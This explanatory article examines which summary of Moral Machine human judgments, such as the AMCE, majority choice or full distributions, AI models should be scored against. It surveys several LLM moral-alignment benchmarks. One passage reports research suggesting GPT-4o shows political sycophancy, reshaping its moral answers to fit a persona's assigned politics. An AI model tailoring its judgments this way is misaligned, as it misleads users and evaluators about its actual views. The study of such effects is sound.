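# Which summary of human moral judgments should AI models be scored against?

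## Moral dilemmas, disagreement and the need for a summary

A large language model is an AI system, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that answers questions in ordinary text. To test whether a model's moral preferences resemble people's, researchers give it dilemmas and compare its choices with those of human respondents. Most dilemmas have no established correct answer, so the human choices serve as the standard. But people disagree, so researchers have to summarize their conflicting choices before they can score a model against them. The summary used as the target can be an average, the option most people chose, or the full distribution of choices, and the same model can score well against one and poorly against another.

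### The Moral Machine experiment

The human choices often come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they put it online on June 23, 2016 as a companion survey to a paper published that day, and that it crashed half an hour later. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Anyone with an internet connection could take part, so the sample was self-selected.

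A visitor saw pictures of two outcomes under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one. Each outcome was certain to kill a group of one to five characters and spare another group. The site had 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Dilemmas came in sessions of 13, though people could stop early or continue into another session.

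Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, put the Moral Machine's picture dilemmas into words so that language models could answer them too. In one, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it continues ahead, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

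Survey researchers call this kind of study a conjoint experiment. Respondents choose between or rate options that have several features, which the researcher varies at random. Each option is a profile, each feature that varies is an attribute, and the values an attribute can take are its levels. In the dilemma above, the profile on the crossing has the levels "older", "pedestrian" and "crossing illegally", and its members die if the car stays on course. The profile in the car has the levels "younger" and "passenger", no traffic signal applies to it, and its members die if the car swerves.

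Someone who saves the passengers here might be favoring youth, protecting the people in the car or punishing jaywalkers. We cannot tell these motives apart from one answer, but we can from answers to many dilemmas in which the boy is sometimes on the crossing and the elderly are sometimes crossing on green. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto's *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* brought this method into political science for this reason. In one of its surveys, 311 Americans each compared six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed on eight attributes, including age (six levels) and military service (two).

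The Moral Machine also used forced choice, so visitors had to pick one outcome and could not judge the two equal. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues note in *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2019) that forcing a choice may make respondents think harder about trade-offs, while separate ratings let them approve or reject both options. Bigman and Gray argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the forced-choice format made people appear to want lives treated unequally.

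### How the site paired the two sides

In the candidate survey, a computer drew each candidate's levels independently, so a respondent could face two women or two veterans. The Moral Machine instead set "elderly always against young", according to Awad and colleagues' supplement, and likewise men against women, fit against large, high status against low, humans against pets, and more characters against fewer. Each session had two dilemmas on each of these six character attributes, plus one entirely random dilemma. Three further attributes described the situation and varied at random within the twelve structured dilemmas.

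| Attribute | Levels | How the two sides differed |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans, pets | humans on one side, the same number of pets on the other |
| Age | younger, older | each younger character faced an older one of the same gender |
| Gender | female, male | the same characters in female and male versions |
| Fitness | fitter, less fit | each fitter character faced a less fit one of the same gender |
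| Social status | higher, lower | each higher-status character faced a lower-status one |
| Number | more, fewer | identical groups, with one to four extra characters on one side |
| Intervention | stay, swerve | one group died if the car stayed on course, the other if it swerved |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians, passengers | pedestrians against passengers, or against other pedestrians |
| Law | legal, illegal crossing | no signals, or a green or red signal for pedestrians; two pedestrian groups got opposite signals |

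"Young" and "old" are relative here. An ordinary adult counted as older when compared with a child and younger when compared with a pensioner, which is why a man and a woman are on the "younger" side of the dilemma above.

The two sides did not always differ on the last two attributes in the table, so Awad and colleagues measured the effect of being a pedestrian only where pedestrians faced passengers and there were no signals. They measured the effect of the law only where one group of pedestrians was crossing legally and another illegally. All nine of their headline figures therefore compare opposite levels of an attribute.

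Awad and colleagues put the effect of age at 0.49, meaning that respondents spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older one. Each of these dilemmas had one younger and one older group, and exactly one survived, so the two rates must add up to 100%. Respondents therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

Suppose instead that the site had drawn the age of each side independently, as the candidate survey would have done. Half of the young groups would then have faced another young group, and half of the old groups another old group. Respondents spare exactly half of the groups in such dilemmas, whatever they think about age. With no change in respondents' views, the overall rates would become 62.25% for the young and 37.75% for the old, and the gap would shrink from 49 points to 24.5.

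Awad and colleagues were aware of this. The site later added a small share of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but they left those out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, raise those of the three situational attributes, and leave the effect of number unchanged. *Choice-Level Analysis*, a guide to analyzing conjoint data, makes a related distinction between questions about a single profile and questions about a comparison, such as whether voters choose a white candidate over a non-white one. Whether people spare the young over the old is also a question about a comparison.

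### Disagreement, and too many dilemmas

Many decisions can go against even a strong average preference. The preference on age was one of the three strongest in the data, yet about a quarter of the decisions went the other way. The preference for letting the car stay on course was only 0.06, a split of roughly 53% to 47%.

Countries also differ. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 of them by the strength of the nine preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. But none of the nine preferences reversed when the team split the 492,921 people who filled in an optional survey by age, gender, income, education, politics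 or religion.

Moral judgments need summarizing both because people disagree and because there are so many dilemmas. Awad and colleagues calculated that the site could generate about 25.6 million structured dilemmas, spread very unevenly over the attributes. Only about 8,300 concern age, while 21 million concern number, yet each attribute drew roughly six million decisions. If all versions had been equally likely, each age dilemma would have drawn some 700 answers, enough to show how opinion divided on that exact case. Most number dilemmas can have had at most one answer, which cannot show a division of opinion. To learn anything about number, a researcher has to pool different dilemmas.

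### What goes into one alignment score

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a common measure of its size). Most answered 10,000 generated dilemmas, while models that reason at length before answering got 5,000. Takemoto gave each configuration a single score, its distance from human preferences. Larger models tended to be closer, and a tenfold increase in size was associated with a distance about 21% shorter.

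That number depends on three decisions, one of which is the choice of target. Takemoto used the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one of its attributes changes level. There are nine attributes, so the target is the list of nine AMCEs that Awad and colleagues estimated from people's responses.

The alignment distance is the rule that turns the gap between model and target into a number. Takemoto used Euclidean distance, which squares the gap on each of the nine attributes, adds the squares and takes the square root. This rule ignores the direction of a gap. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) reported an effect of about −0.4 for Claude 3 Opus on pedestrians against passengers, which means it favored passengers. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet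 was about 0.5, a strong preference for pedestrians. The human figure is 0.1, so the two models miss by similar amounts, about 0.5 for Opus and 0.4 for Sonnet, although Opus reverses the human preference and Sonnet exaggerates it. A rule that counted only agreement in direction would pass Sonnet and fail Opus.

The remaining decision is which people and dilemmas to average over. Takemoto's human figures pool visitors from all countries, and both the people and the models answered dilemmas about cars with failed brakes. A different population or mix of dilemmas could give different averages, even with the same target and distance rule.

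Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, started with the same human data but made nearly all of these choices differently. They kept three attributes (number, age and status) and four countries (the United States, China, Japan and Mexico). Instead of raw AMCEs, they used the scores on the Moral Machine's official results website, which rescales each country's AMCE from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. On sparing more lives, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68, though Japanese respondents also preferred to save the larger group. Their dilemmas were about which person a robot should help first, and they mainly tested whether a model's answers put the countries in the right order.

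Four models largely failed that test across 57,600 decisions. This is consistent with Takemoto's finding, because a model that gives every country the same answer can be close to the world average and still miss every difference between countries.

To keep these decisions apart, it helps to distinguish the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to learn, from the estimator, which is the procedure that computes a value for it from data. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues for stating the estimand precisely, in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. To estimate the age effect, Awad and colleagues ran a linear regression of whether respondents spared a group on whether that group was the younger one, with weights to correct for the site having shown dilemmas without traffic signals more often. Adding young-against-young and old-against-old dilemmas would halve the result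 without changing the regression, because the estimand would now be an average over a different set of comparisons. The alignment distance is calculated later, from the estimates for people and for the model. If the estimand is poorly chosen, improving the estimator or the distance will not fix the problem.

### Three candidate targets

Go back to the three elderly pedestrians and the three younger passengers, and suppose that 60% of people would spare the passengers.

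- **Majority target:** sparing the passengers is the right answer, and a model either gives it or does not.
- **Distributional matching:** a model does best if it spares the passengers with a probability of 60%.
- **Average effect:** the dilemma has no right answer of its own, and the 60% goes into an average over many dilemmas, which shows how far age (or another attribute) shifts people's choices and how far it should shift the model's.

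Takemoto contrasts the average-effect approach with benchmarks such as ETHICS and Moral Stories, whose makers used crowdsourced labels to fix the correct answers.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favor of the younger group in every dilemma about age, so the human age effect is 0.20. A model that always spares the younger group agrees with the majority every time, but its age effect is 1.00, five times the human figure. A model that spares the younger group with 60% probability in each dilemma matches both the human split and the average effect. A third model always spares the younger group in six out of ten dilemmas and always spares the older group in the other four. Its age effect matches the human figure exactly, but it disagrees with the majority in four out of ten dilemmas and does not reproduce the human split in any dilemma.

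## The average marginal component effect and how benchmarks use it

Researchers who test language models took the average marginal component effect (AMCE) from political science. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for questions such as whether voters tend to choose rich candidates over poor ones. The effect of wealth may depend on whether the candidate is conservative or liberal, and on who the rival is. The AMCE averages these effects into one number.

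### What the AMCE compares

Suppose each profile has three attributes, A, B and C, where A is age (1 for young, 0 for old). Call the profile [ABC] and its opponent [A'B'C']. Let Y equal 1 if a respondent spares the profile and 0 if the respondent spares the opponent. The AMCE of age is then:

E[Y([1BC],[A'B'C']) − Y([0BC],[A'B'C'])]

The first Y is the respondent's choice when the profile is young. The second is the same respondent's choice when the profile is old and everything else, including the opponent, stays the same. E is the average of the difference between the two over the profile's other attributes (B and C), its opponents (A', B' and C') and the respondents. Each combination of attributes counts in proportion to how often it appears.

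The young and old versions of the profile each face the same opponent, who may be young or old, rather than each other. The AMCE is the difference in how often the two versions win. It is therefore closely related to the Borda rule, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats.

This invented example has only two attributes, age and whether a group is crossing the road legally. A computer picks both at random for each group, with equal chances. The table gives the share of people who would spare the group in each situation.

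| The group is crossing | Its opponent | Share sparing it if young | Share sparing it if old | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| legally | young, legal | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| legally | young, illegal | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| legally | old, legal | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| legally | old, illegal | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| illegally | young, legal | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| illegally | young, illegal | 50% | 30% | 20 |
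| illegally | old, legal | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| illegally | old, illegal | 70% | 50% | 20 |

The AMCE of age is the average of the last column, 17.5 percentage points or 0.175. To find out how people choose between the young and the old, we would look only at cases where a young group is paired with an old one. People spare the young in 70%, 90%, 40% and 70% of those cases, or 67.5% on average, and the old in the other 32.5%. The gap of 35 points is a head-to-head contrast, and it is exactly twice the AMCE. A head-to-head contrast covers only cases where the two options have opposite levels of an attribute, and it is the share choosing one level minus the share choosing the other.

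### Why a difference in means is enough

In any one dilemma, a respondent sees a group that is either young or old, so nobody can observe both halves of the formula for the same person and dilemma. Randomization solves this problem. If the computer draws age independently of everything else, the young groups and the old groups will have, on average, the same mix of other attributes, opponents and respondents. Any difference in how often people spare young and old groups must then come from age or chance.

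A researcher can therefore take the share of young groups that people spared and subtract the share of old groups they spared. In the example, these shares are the averages of the third and fourth columns, 58.75% and 41.25%, and the difference is again 17.5 points. Each share is a marginal mean, the average probability that people choose a profile with a given level.

Hainmueller and colleagues showed that this estimator is unbiased however respondents decide, whether they weigh up all the attributes or follow a rule of thumb. This makes the method practical when there are far more possible profiles than answers. Their candidate survey allowed 186,624 possible candidates, and respondents judged 1,733 pairs. Almost no candidate can have come up twice, but each gender appeared in about half of the 3,466 profiles, which is plenty for comparing men with women.

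The method requires that a respondent's choice not depend on earlier dilemmas or on which option comes first. Researchers can partly check both assumptions, for example by comparing respondents' first choices with their later ones.

Some combinations of attributes make no sense, and the estimator has to account for their exclusion. In a survey about immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues ruled out research scientists with less than two years of college. Simply comparing scientists with janitors would then partly reflect differences in education. The estimator instead compares occupations among immigrants with the same education, then averages the differences, leaving out education levels that one of the occupations cannot have.

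The Moral Machine's figures are also called AMCEs, but the formula requires the same opponent to face both versions of a group. The site always paired young with old, so no opponent ever faced both. Its 0.49 for age is therefore a head-to-head contrast, like the 35 points in the example. Awad and colleagues argue that the pairing does not bias their estimates and only limits them to dilemmas of this kind. That is good enough for scoring models if the models answer dilemmas with the same pairing, because drawing each group's age independently would halve their effect of age.

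### From four models to 75

Takemoto's first study, in 2023, met that condition by generating dilemmas with the Moral Machine's procedure. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 each received 50,000 dilemmas, and GPT-4 received 10,000 because of its cost. The prompt asked for "Case 1" or "Case 2", and Takemoto dropped any answer that chose neither. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a usable answer about 95% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 80%. A larger Llama 2 almost never gave one, so it has no score.

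The two GPT models were closest to the human figures and PaLM 2 was furthest away. PaLM 2 tended to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, the answer was often that fewer people would die, which was false. Its AMCE for number may therefore reflect either a preference for saving fewer lives or a failure to compare the two groups correctly, and an AMCE computed from choices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

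Bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the comparison to 52 models in 2024. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 came closest to people, at a distance of 0.6. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but open models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9. Larger open models tended to be closer to people (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54).

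Newer versions were often no better. The distance of Google's small Gemma model grew from 1.1 to 2.0 over two updates, and that of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama grew from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. Many models also had preferences in the same direction as people's, but stronger. GPT-4's AMCEs for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. All of these models are now long out of date, so the two studies matter mainly because they introduced the method.

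Takemoto's January 2026 study of 75 model configurations made the link between size and distance its main subject. Distance was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a tenfold increase in size reduced distance by about 21%. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50).

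The pattern remained after Takemoto controlled for model family and release date. Release date had no detectable effect, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear. The sizes of the proprietary models are published estimates because their makers do not disclose them.

Models that reason at length before answering were closer to the human figures, especially among small models. In Takemoto's regression, the effect of reasoning on the base-10 logarithm of the distance from those figures is −0.156, plus 0.057 for every tenfold increase in model size. Assuming size is in billions of parameters, the unit that fits the other coefficients, reasoning shortens the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. The advantage disappears at around 550 billion. These percentages are rough because the underlying estimates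 are uncertain.

Larger models do not come closer to people on every moral test. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral vignettes about concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than people did, and less on the other concerns. The task, the human sample and the measure all differ from Takemoto's, so both results can be right. But Takemoto's 2026 result covers nine averages from car-crash dilemmas, so we should be wary of concluding from it that moral alignment generally improves with scale.

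### Targets for groups, countries and languages

Takemoto's target pools everyone who used the Moral Machine. Researchers can also calculate an AMCE for one group of respondents, which Hainmueller and colleagues call a conditional AMCE. Kim, Kwon and colleagues used conditional AMCEs to test whether a model can answer as a member of a group would (*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, 2025). They told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to adopt one of 14 personas, such as "a conservative person" or a man, and compared the resulting AMCEs with those of the matching human group.

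The personas had mixed effects. For 13 of the 14 personas, GPT-3.5 was closer to the matching group than it was to people in general when given no persona. For GPT-4o, this was true of only six. GPT-4o's distance was 0.85 with no persona, 0.71 as an older person and 1.16 as a progressive. These comparisons are a little hard to interpret because each persona changes both the prompt and the group the model is compared with.

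Conservative and progressive respondents gave similar answers in the Moral Machine, but GPT-4o's answers under the corresponding personas were 0.48 apart, much further than for any other pair of personas. Under the progressive persona, it reversed the human preference for sparing people of higher status. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of political sycophancy, with the model fitting its answers to the politics that the prompt assigns to it. Scoring the model against a single worldwide target would not have revealed that it exaggerates the differences between groups.

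Ng and Kasneci (June 2026) used country-specific targets for their robot dilemmas. They measured each model's share of choices over 100 answers to a prompt. This share is in different units from a rescaled AMCE, so they compared only the order of the four countries. They used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is the share of country pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, with ties counting as neither. Overall, τ was 0.086 over 864 pairs. Mistral Large reached 0.315, and the other three models were close to zero.

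Ties explain part of this. In almost half of the outputs on many against few, the model chose at the same rate for all four countries, so there was no order to score. One type of prompt raised τ to 0.319, although it made the results on many against few worse. It contained examples of how people in the country tend to choose, which Ng and Kasneci had written to fit the target, so it gave the model some of the information it was being tested on.

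Asking the models to reason step by step without such examples gave a τ of −0.079. This does not necessarily conflict with Takemoto's finding on reasoning, because the studies used different methods and targets. Takemoto compared reasoning models and modes against a world average, while Ng and Kasneci changed the prompt and compared the models against an order of countries.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same human data but a different score. It tests 19 models with dilemmas in 107 languages, covering the six character attributes and leaving out the three about the situation. For each attribute, it records the share of dilemmas in which the model spared one side, such as the young. This share is a marginal mean and runs from 0 to 1, while an AMCE runs from −1 to 1. If the young always face the old, doubling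 the share and subtracting 1 gives the AMCE, so a share of 74.5% becomes the familiar 0.49.

The conversion does not affect which model is closest on a given set of dilemmas, but it does affect the size of the distances. A distance of 0.6 means a much closer match in the 2024 study than in this benchmark. Jin and colleagues calculate that 0.6 in this benchmark corresponds to a typical gap of about 24.5 percentage points on each of the six attributes. Only three models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. The best GPT-4 version in the 2024 study also had a distance of 0.6, but there it corresponds to a typical gap of 0.2 on each of nine AMCEs, or 10 percentage points as a share.

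Distances also varied by language. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest model overall, had a distance of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. For most models, the distance did not correlate significantly with how many people speak the language.

### Do nine averages preserve value pluralism?

Takemoto (2026) argues that the Moral Machine approach has an advantage over benchmarks with a single correct answer because it measures the relative strength of different moral considerations, "yielding preference distributions that capture value pluralism". The claim about relative strength is right. The target has separate figures for considerations such as age, law and number, and it distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones. It also does not treat the larger side of a 75 to 25 split as the correct answer.

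However, the target contains only one average per attribute, not a distribution, and very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same average. For example, two populations might judge dilemmas about age, with one to five people on each side and all five sizes equally likely.

- In the first population, everyone agrees on every dilemma. They spare the older person when there is one person on each side, and the younger group otherwise.
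- In the second, people disagree about every dilemma. Four-fifths of them always spare the younger group, and one-fifth always spare the older one.

Both populations spare the young 80% of the time, so both have a head-to-head contrast of 0.60. A benchmark that uses this number as its target would treat them as identical, even though only the second contains any disagreement. If we want to capture value pluralism, we need to keep this difference.

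The model's figure has the same problem. The human figure averages over millions of people, while a single model's figure averages only over dilemmas and any randomness in its answers. Jin and colleagues credit Llama 3.1 70B with capturing the nuances of human judgment "probabilistically", but they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. At that setting, a model that spares the young 75% of the time chooses the young in some prompts and the old in others, like the earlier example of a model that matched the human average but never the human split.

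Averages for each attribute also leave out how the attributes interact. People might favor the young strongly when they cross legally but only weakly when they jaywalk. Hainmueller and colleagues define a separate quantity for this, the average component interaction effect, which here is the difference between age's effect in the two cases. Takemoto's nine numbers include no interactions, so a model could match all nine while combining the attributes in a way that few people would.

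Separate targets for countries or political groups capture disagreement between groups but not within them, because each group's target is still one average per attribute. Since none of the nine preferences reversed in any demographic group, splitting the Moral Machine's respondents this way gives targets that all favor the young, some more strongly than others. No target represents the people who would consistently spare the old, and their answers only slightly lower their group's average preference for the young.

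## Whether the average effect shows what most people prefer

An average can conceal what most people prefer, as well as what a minority prefers. If most people mildly prefer to spare the young and a smaller number strongly prefer to spare the old, the AMCE of being young can be negative. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, 2022) showed that this can happen even when every respondent ranks all the options consistently. They objected to the common practice of treating AMCEs as evidence of what the majority wants.

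Their argument started a dispute with a team that included the three researchers who had proposed the AMCE. Both teams accept that the AMCE can contradict what the majority prefers, but they disagree about how much this matters. Other researchers have kept using it, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still describes it as one of the quantities that researchers most commonly use conjoint experiments to estimate.

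### An example with five respondents

In *Conjoint Controversy*, a talk on the dispute, Imai (2020) reproduces a five-voter example that Abramson and colleagues used to make their case. The voters choose between candidates who are male or female and Republican or Democratic. We recast the example as moral dilemmas by replacing men with young people, women with old people, Republicans with pedestrians and Democrats with car passengers. This leaves the rankings and the arithmetic unchanged.

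There are then four possible groups: young pedestrians (YP), old pedestrians (OP), young passengers (YC, with C for car) and old passengers (OC). The respondents rank them as follows, starting with the group they would most like to spare:

- Respondents 1, 2 and 3: YP, OP, YC, OC
- Respondents 4 and 5: OC, OP, YC, YP

Respondents 1–3 put pedestrians ahead of passengers and use age only to choose between two groups in the same position. Respondents 4 and 5 put the old ahead of the young and favor passengers only when both groups are the same age. These rankings determine each respondent's choice in all six possible dilemmas.

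| Dilemma | Respondents 1–3 spare | Respondents 4–5 spare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YP against OP | YP | OP | YP wins 3–2 |
| YC against OC | YC | OC | YC wins 3–2 |
| YP against OC | YP | OC | YP wins 3–2 |
| OP against YC | OP | OP | OP wins 5–0 |
| YP against YC | YP | YC | YP wins 3–2 |
| OP against OC | OP | OC | OP wins 3–2 |

The top two rows show that a majority prefers the young when all else is equal. The young also win three of the four dilemmas in which they face the old. But the AMCE of being young is negative.

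To calculate the AMCE, we add up the votes for each age. Young pedestrians get nine votes and young passengers get five, so the young get 14. Old pedestrians get ten and old passengers get six, so the old get 16. Each total is out of 30, because each age has two groups, each group faces three opponents, and five respondents judge each matchup. The AMCE is 14/30 − 16/30, or −1/15. On average, a group is about 6.7 percentage points less likely to survive if it is young.

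This result comes from the dilemma between old pedestrians and young passengers, which the young lose by five votes. They win their other three dilemmas against the old by one vote each.

### Why some respondents count for more

Abramson and colleagues traced the problem to how the AMCE combines people's rankings. If all profiles are equally common, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores. Under the Borda rule, each respondent gives a group one point for every group they rank below it, so the four groups get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

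Respondents 1–3 each give the young groups 3 + 1 = 4 points and the old groups 2 + 0 = 2, so the young lead by two points. Respondents 4 and 5 each give the old groups 3 + 2 = 5 points and the young groups 1 + 0 = 1, so the old lead by four. The young groups' net score across all five respondents is 3 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −2. This is the same two-vote deficit as before, because each Borda point is a vote in one of the dilemmas.

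On age, respondents 4 and 5 each have twice as much influence as respondent 1, 2 or 3. Both teams describe this as a difference in preference intensity, but they use "intensity" to mean only how far an attribute moves a person's ranking of whole profiles. Respondent 1 may feel very strongly that the young should live, but if respondent 1 feels even more strongly about pedestrians, age only breaks ties and the preference for the young counts as mild.

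Intensity in this sense also depends on which attributes the researcher includes. If every person in the survey's dilemmas were a pedestrian, the only dilemma would be young pedestrians against old pedestrians. Three of the five respondents would favor the young, and all five would have equal influence, even though nobody's opinion about age had changed.

The Borda rule can also fail to choose an option that beats every rival. Young pedestrians win all three of their dilemmas, but old pedestrians have the highest Borda score, ten points to nine. A version of this score appears in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which analyzes training AI models on people's preferences.

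### How much an AMCE reveals about the majority

Abramson and colleagues also developed a way to bound the share of people who prefer a given feature. An example with four groups shows how such bounds can work. Anyone who always favors the young when position is equal gives the young groups a total of two to four more Borda points than the old groups. Dividing this difference by six, the number of points two groups would get if each beat all three opponents, gives an individual AMCE between 1/3 and 2/3. People who always favor the old have individual AMCEs between −2/3 and −1/3.

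If everyone is in one of these two camps, anywhere from 27% to 60% of people could prefer the young when the average is −1/15. The true share in the example is 60%, the highest possible, because the majority's preference is as mild as it can be and the minority's is as intense as it can be.

These bounds get wider as researchers add attributes. With two attributes of two levels each, an AMCE of zero is compatible with any share between 33% and 67%. With three such attributes the range is 20% to 80%, and with nine it is 0.4% to 99.6%. These are extreme cases, and real preferences are unlikely to produce them. If everyone's preference were equally intense, for example, everyone would have the same influence on the AMCE, and its sign would match the majority's preference.

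### The reply: elections depend on intensity

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, agree that a positive AMCE does not show that most voters prefer an attribute. They argue that it measures something more useful, the attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share. For example, an AMCE of −0.02 for male candidates means that a randomly chosen man would get, on average, two percentage points less of the vote than a randomly chosen woman if both faced opponents from the same pool.

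This holds however voters form their preferences, as long as the experiment's candidates and respondents resemble those in the election. If the four groups in our example were candidates and the five respondents were the electorate, the old candidates would get more votes on average. A party that chose candidates by the majority's preference on age would lower its average vote share.

Bansak and colleagues also extended the Borda result to surveys in which some profiles are more common than others. They define a profile's expected Borda score as Q × Pr(the respondent prefers it to a random opponent), where Q is the number of possible profiles, so common opponents count for more. They prove that the AMCE is proportional to the difference in these scores between two levels if the survey draws the two profiles in each pair independently.

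Their main argument for counting intensity is an example about handedness. Suppose voters choosing between two otherwise identical candidates would pick the one who shares their dominant hand. Most people are right-handed, so a huge majority would prefer right-handed candidates, perhaps larger than the majority on age or experience. But real candidates are never otherwise identical, and handedness would decide almost no votes. Its AMCE would be close to zero, which is the right answer for someone who wants to know what affects elections.

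They point out that average treatment effects in medicine have the same property. If a drug saves a few lives and gives many people temporary side effects, its average effect on long-term health can be good even though most patients get only the side effects.

Bansak and colleagues reviewed 82 articles about voting in four journals to show that vote shares matter to their field. Vote share or individual vote choice was a key outcome in 87% of them. Ganter's (2021) review, *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, supports the critics. It distinguishes studies of what people prefer from studies of which profile will win in a real selection process. Of the 61 articles Ganter examined that used forced-choice conjoint experiments, 52 were about preferences, nine were mixed, and none was purely about selection. Yet all but two of the 61 used AMCEs or figures derived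 from them.

The reviews cover different sets of articles, so they don't contradict each other. Researchers often want to know about vote shares when they study elections and about preferences when they run conjoint experiments. Moral alignment benchmarks resemble the preference studies, because no real process selects a winner from the dilemmas.

### Counting dilemmas or counting people

Bansak and colleagues discuss two alternatives to the AMCE that use majority rule. One is the **probability of winning**, the share of contests in which a profile with a given attribute gets most of the votes. In the example, the young win three of their four dilemmas against the old, so their probability of winning is 75%.

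The **fraction preferring an attribute** is the share of people who choose it more often than the alternative. Respondents 1–3 spare the young in three of the four dilemmas, and respondents 4 and 5 never do, so the fraction preferring the young is 60%.

If we instead pool all 20 answers to these dilemmas, respondents spare the young in nine of them, or 45%. The same answers therefore give a majority for sparing the young if we count dilemmas or people, but not if we count individual answers.

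Both alternatives are harder to estimate than the AMCE. Bansak and colleagues count 16,383 possible contests between a male and a female candidate when there are eight attributes with two levels each. A survey in which 1,000 people answer 20 questions each would provide little more than one answer per contest, far too few to identify each majority winner. However, simulations by Bansak and colleagues suggest that a statistical model can use everyone's answers to predict the result of each contest.

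Estimating the fraction of people who prefer an attribute requires classifying each person, but a typical survey has only a few relevant answers from each. Mistakes in classifying people do not average out. In the Moral Machine, a session included two dilemmas about age. Suppose someone would spare the young in 60% of such dilemmas, independently each time. They would spare the young both times in only 36% of sessions, give one answer each way in 48%, and appear to prefer the old in 16%.

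Bansak and colleagues therefore recommend other research designs for finding out what most people prefer, such as asking them directly which level of an attribute they prefer. They also doubt that election researchers should want to measure this, because it would make handedness look important.

### Comparing opposite levels directly

Ganter objects that the AMCE mixes preferences with the composition of the survey. Pairs in which both options have the same level of an attribute pull its AMCE toward zero. If each option's age is drawn independently as young or old, the AMCE is 0.5 even if everyone always spares the young over the old. For an attribute with four equally common levels, the maximum is 0.75. The same AMCE can therefore represent preferences of different strength for different attributes.

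Ganter proposes the average component preference, which uses only pairs whose two options have different levels of the attribute. It subtracts 50% from a level's success rate against each of the other levels, then averages the differences.

The average feature choice probability is a more specific measure. It is the probability that people choose a profile with one level of a feature over a profile with another particular level. marginaleffects' *Conjoint experiments*, a guide to analyzing such data with that statistics package, attributes the measure to later work by Abramson and colleagues. It applies the measure to a survey that asked respondents which of two immigrants to admit. They chose an applicant with broken English over a fluent one 40.7% of the time and the fluent one 59.3% of the time, a difference of 18.6 points.

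The AMCE for the same two levels is only 6.8 points. It also includes contests against applicants who used an interpreter or who tried to speak English but could not, and contests between applicants with the same language skills. Abramson and colleagues regard the applicants with other levels of English as irrelevant to the comparison. Including them can make an AMCE positive even when respondents usually choose the other level in direct comparisons.

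These measures solve a problem, but they would not change the result for the five respondents. The average feature choice probability for the young is 45%, and the average component preference is negative. Both measures average over all the answers, so a person whose choices depend heavily on age has more influence than one who uses it only to break ties. Bansak and colleagues note that the average component preference combines direction and intensity, as the AMCE does.

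### Estimating individual preferences with a neural network

A newer method makes it easier to estimate what fraction of people prefer an attribute. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) assumes that each respondent attaches a value to every attribute level, adds up the values for each profile and tends to choose the profile with the higher total. A neural network predicts these values from characteristics such as age, income and party, so each person's answers help estimate the preferences of similar people. Researchers can then count the respondents whose predicted value for a given level is positive.

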